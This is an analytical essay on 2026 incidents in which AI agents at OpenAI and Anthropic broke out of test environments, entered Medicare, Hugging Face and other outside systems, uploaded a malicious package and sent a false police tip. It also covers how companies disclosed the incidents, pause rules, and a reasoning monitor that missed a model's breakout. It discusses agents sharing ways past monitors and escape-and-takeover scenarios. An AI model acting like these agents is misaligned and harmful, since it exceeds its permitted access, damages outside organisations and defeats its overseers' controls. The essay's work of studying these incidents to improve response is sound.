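Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read some non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of old test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public.

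The agency's staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. But the flaw was still there when the agency tested for it, so for almost three months anyone else who found it could have used it. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's Sam Altman that he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

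Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs. The company began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Two of the three organisations whose systems the models entered had not noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed.

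The police tip was less serious. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model sent false information about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of the tip 81 days later, when Anthropic told them.

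### Where the time went

In the Medicare case, 83 days passed between the break-in and the email. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. Anthropic took about three months to discover the April incidents, but notified the organisations within three days of identifying them. Most of the delay was in detecting the incidents, and the rest was in reporting them. No court or legislature delayed either step.

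The 29 days were partly due to deliberation, though. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish investigating so it could give the Australian agencies a detailed account, and now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It could have sent a short warning in August and the details in September.

Anthropic published quickly and got something important wrong. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (making a model behave as intended). In their written reasoning, the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise, and Anthropic took that reasoning largely at face value. By September, after more experiments, Anthropic had concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that they were on the real internet, and that their conduct was misaligned.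 The early report still let the affected organisations start repairs, and a correction six weeks later did them little harm.

The Hugging Face case fits the pattern less well. OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but the staff on call decided to let the test continue. The crash on 4 July gave the company another chance. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not then know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered, although others in the company did. As on the morning of 11 September, information did not reach the people who needed it.

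Here, people who were free to decide judged badly. Stopping that one test might not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents found another way out after the rebuild, but suspending all such tests until somebody could explain the messages probably would have.

### Old rules and missing rules

Where a familiar rule existed, people mostly followed it. On 6 July, one day after responders discovered the damage, OpenAI told the maker of the package store about the flaw its agents had used. Security engineers have had a routine for reporting flaws for decades, but they had no comparable routine for telling a stranger that their agent had broken into the stranger's system. OpenAI seems to have used the same flaw-reporting routine for Medicare, so its report of a break-in by an AI agent arrived as a tip about a "security vulnerability" in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

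Automatic rules worked faster. One of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and PyPI's defences removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had installed it. The Philadelphia site's spam filter blocked the false tip, though its designers presumably had human pranksters in mind.

The companies lacked rules for their own conduct. Anthropic admits somebody should have checked every internet connection before the tests began, and that watching the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner. At OpenAI, no rule required the on-call staff to stop a test when agents left their permitted area.

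The break-ins were also slower than the phrase "machine speed" suggests. Each of Anthropic's test runs took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. At Hugging Face, nearly two days passed between the agents' first access to confidential information and the copying of the code. Someone watching with the authority to stop the agents could have stepped in.

### The rules written since

OpenAI is now writing rules that specify how to respond to particular kinds of behaviour, such as agents coordinating without permission. It is also deciding in advance who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. These are mostly second-order rules, and the incidents suggest that they were badly needed.

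If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm had applied on 19 July, it would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. This assumes that staff would have recognised the alarm as a probable breach of a critical boundary, but at first they did not know what had caused it. The rule would have been easier to apply on 27 June, when responders already knew that agents were misusing the package store.

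Anthropic automated part of its response with a monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for internal evaluations after the October findings.

Governments have mostly issued advice. On 20 October, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue AI agents. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards; CISA, which protects civilian infrastructure from cyberattacks; and the NSA, which handles electronic intelligence. The practices cover preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Such advice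 may help a company that has no plan, but it cannot make a company report an incident before it wants to.

Two sets of legal deadlines for reporting incidents already existed. Under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, a developer must send regulators a first report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer has 10 days if someone dies and 15 for other serious harm. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

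If the five-day limit had applied to the Medicare break-in, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, 24 days before it wrote to Australia. But it would have reported to officials in Brussels, who would then have had to tell Australia. SB 53 probably did not cover the incident, because it counts a loss of control only if someone is injured or killed. Both deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident, so neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found out. A company that searches its records less thoroughly will learn of fewer incidents and so have fewer deadlines to meet.

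The victims had few powers of their own. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that Services Australia could not force other organisations to tell it when they lost data containing Medicare numbers, and that the federal auditor recommended a way to ensure timely notice. That recommendation covered data held elsewhere, but a developer whose agent enters a government system should have a similar duty to tell the agency directly, through a contact that somebody monitors at night.

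### Rehearsals for something worse

Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have also been preparing for larger incidents by working through scenarios in which a runaway AI disrupts banks, telecommunications, power or water, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relies on Axios. The companies have published little about what they learned, so it is hard to tell whether the exercises changed anything.

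In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025), the research organisation RAND described an exercise in which players acted as the US president's senior advisers during a wave of cyberattacks by AI agents. The players struggled to choose a response before they knew whether a foreign state, a criminal or an uncontrolled AI was responsible. The Hugging Face case was a mild version of the same problem. The companies worked out who was responsible by exchanging evidence on 20 July, and might have done so on 17 July if OpenAI had asked whether its own agents were involved.

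Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), recommends agreeing beforehand on the warning signs, when to escalate and how to contain a system. The events of the following summer support this advice, especially on escalation. But an exercise tests the emergency its designers imagined, and its players know that something is about to go wrong, which the on-call engineer on 27 June did not.

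### What can people drill?

The first steps after an alarm are urgent enough to suit Holmes's first-order rules. Staff can rehearse stopping the run, cutting its network connection, saving the logs, replacing exposed passwords and calling the affected organisation. They can do all of this without understanding an agent's motives, so these steps, like a trading halt, can work even when the threat is both urgent and new.

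The more a pause costs relative to a break-in, the stronger the evidence needed to justify it. If a pause costs *C* and the break-in it would prevent costs *L*, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds *C*/*L*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a break-in costs $10 million. Pausing a test for a day at a cost of $100,000 is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being genuine. If the agents process payments for a bank and a day's pause costs $5 million, the chance has to exceed 50%. In that case, somebody should look at the evidence before pausing the agents, unless the bank has a backup.

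A bad trigger could make even pauses that do little harm unworkable. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, a first filter for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them. The four known incidents involved seven runs. A rule that stopped every flagged run would have stopped more than a million for each one involved in those incidents. Anthropic designed the filter for searching, not for emergency stops, but the figures show how selective a trigger for pauses would need to be.

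Restarting is a different kind of decision. OpenAI had time to consult before it resumed testing on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over part of its system. The agents were back on the internet within about a day, and a second opinion from someone who knew about the messages might have changed the decision to resume. People also have to judge what an incident reveals about a model and whether customers can keep using it. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. METR can therefore question the company's account without publishing its secrets, which answers part of Posner's worry about outside reviewers.

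### When the adversary knows the rules

Like the terrorists Posner worried about, AI agents could exploit rules by reading them or by learning through trial and error what gets past a monitor. Agents at OpenAI also shared what they discovered, so other agents could use a method that had worked for one.

Some rules are safer to publish than others. Revealing that staff will cut an agent's connection, or whom they will telephone afterwards, gives the agent little advantage. Revealing exactly which actions set off the alarm, or that it has 30 minutes before anyone must act, could help it a lot. Developers can publish the response and the deadlines while sharing the details of detection only with a few outside reviewers.

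Anthropic tested a monitor that read the models' written reasoning, but it missed the PyPI case, the one that worried the company most. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. Secrecy would not have fixed that weakness. Nurses risk the same mistake when they are told what answer to expect before a double-check. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

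### Does speed defeat the argument?

Holmes assumed that people could think either before a crisis, by preparing a rule, or during it, by consulting. AI may leave too little time for either. OpenAI rebuilt its package store to fix the weaknesses it knew about, and the new defences lasted less than two days. On 19 July, agents kept extending their access for five and a half hours while people investigated. Later models will probably work faster and in larger numbers, so the situation might change before a committee finished discussing it. On this view, the only hope is to let one person, or a defensive AI acting for that person, immediately do whatever seems necessary.

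But a person with unlimited discretion is also too slow to respond to software that acts in seconds, even though Yoo valued a single decision-maker for speed. If only an automatic response is quick enough, somebody has to decide beforehand what it will do, and that decision is a rule. The alternative is to let a defensive AI choose its own response. Because it might misread the situation, as Anthropic's monitor did, its owners would have good reason to limit it in advance, perhaps by letting it disconnect their own company's machines but not attack anyone else's.

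This reply is a much better defense of prepared rules than of courts or legislatures, which played no part in stopping any of these agents. Outsiders helped mainly by publishing what they knew. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar incidents two days later, and the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Meta also disclosed one.

The reply also assumes that the company can still reach the computers the agents run on. OpenAI could end the Hugging Face incident because its agents were running on its own machines, even though they used outside accounts. If a model copied itself to computers around the world, stopping the test would not stop the copies. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND examined some last resorts, including shutting down the internet and detonating nuclear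 weapons at high altitude to destroy electronics, and found that they might not work and could do enormous damage. An official should not have to choose between them alone in a few minutes, but no government has a tested rule for that situation.
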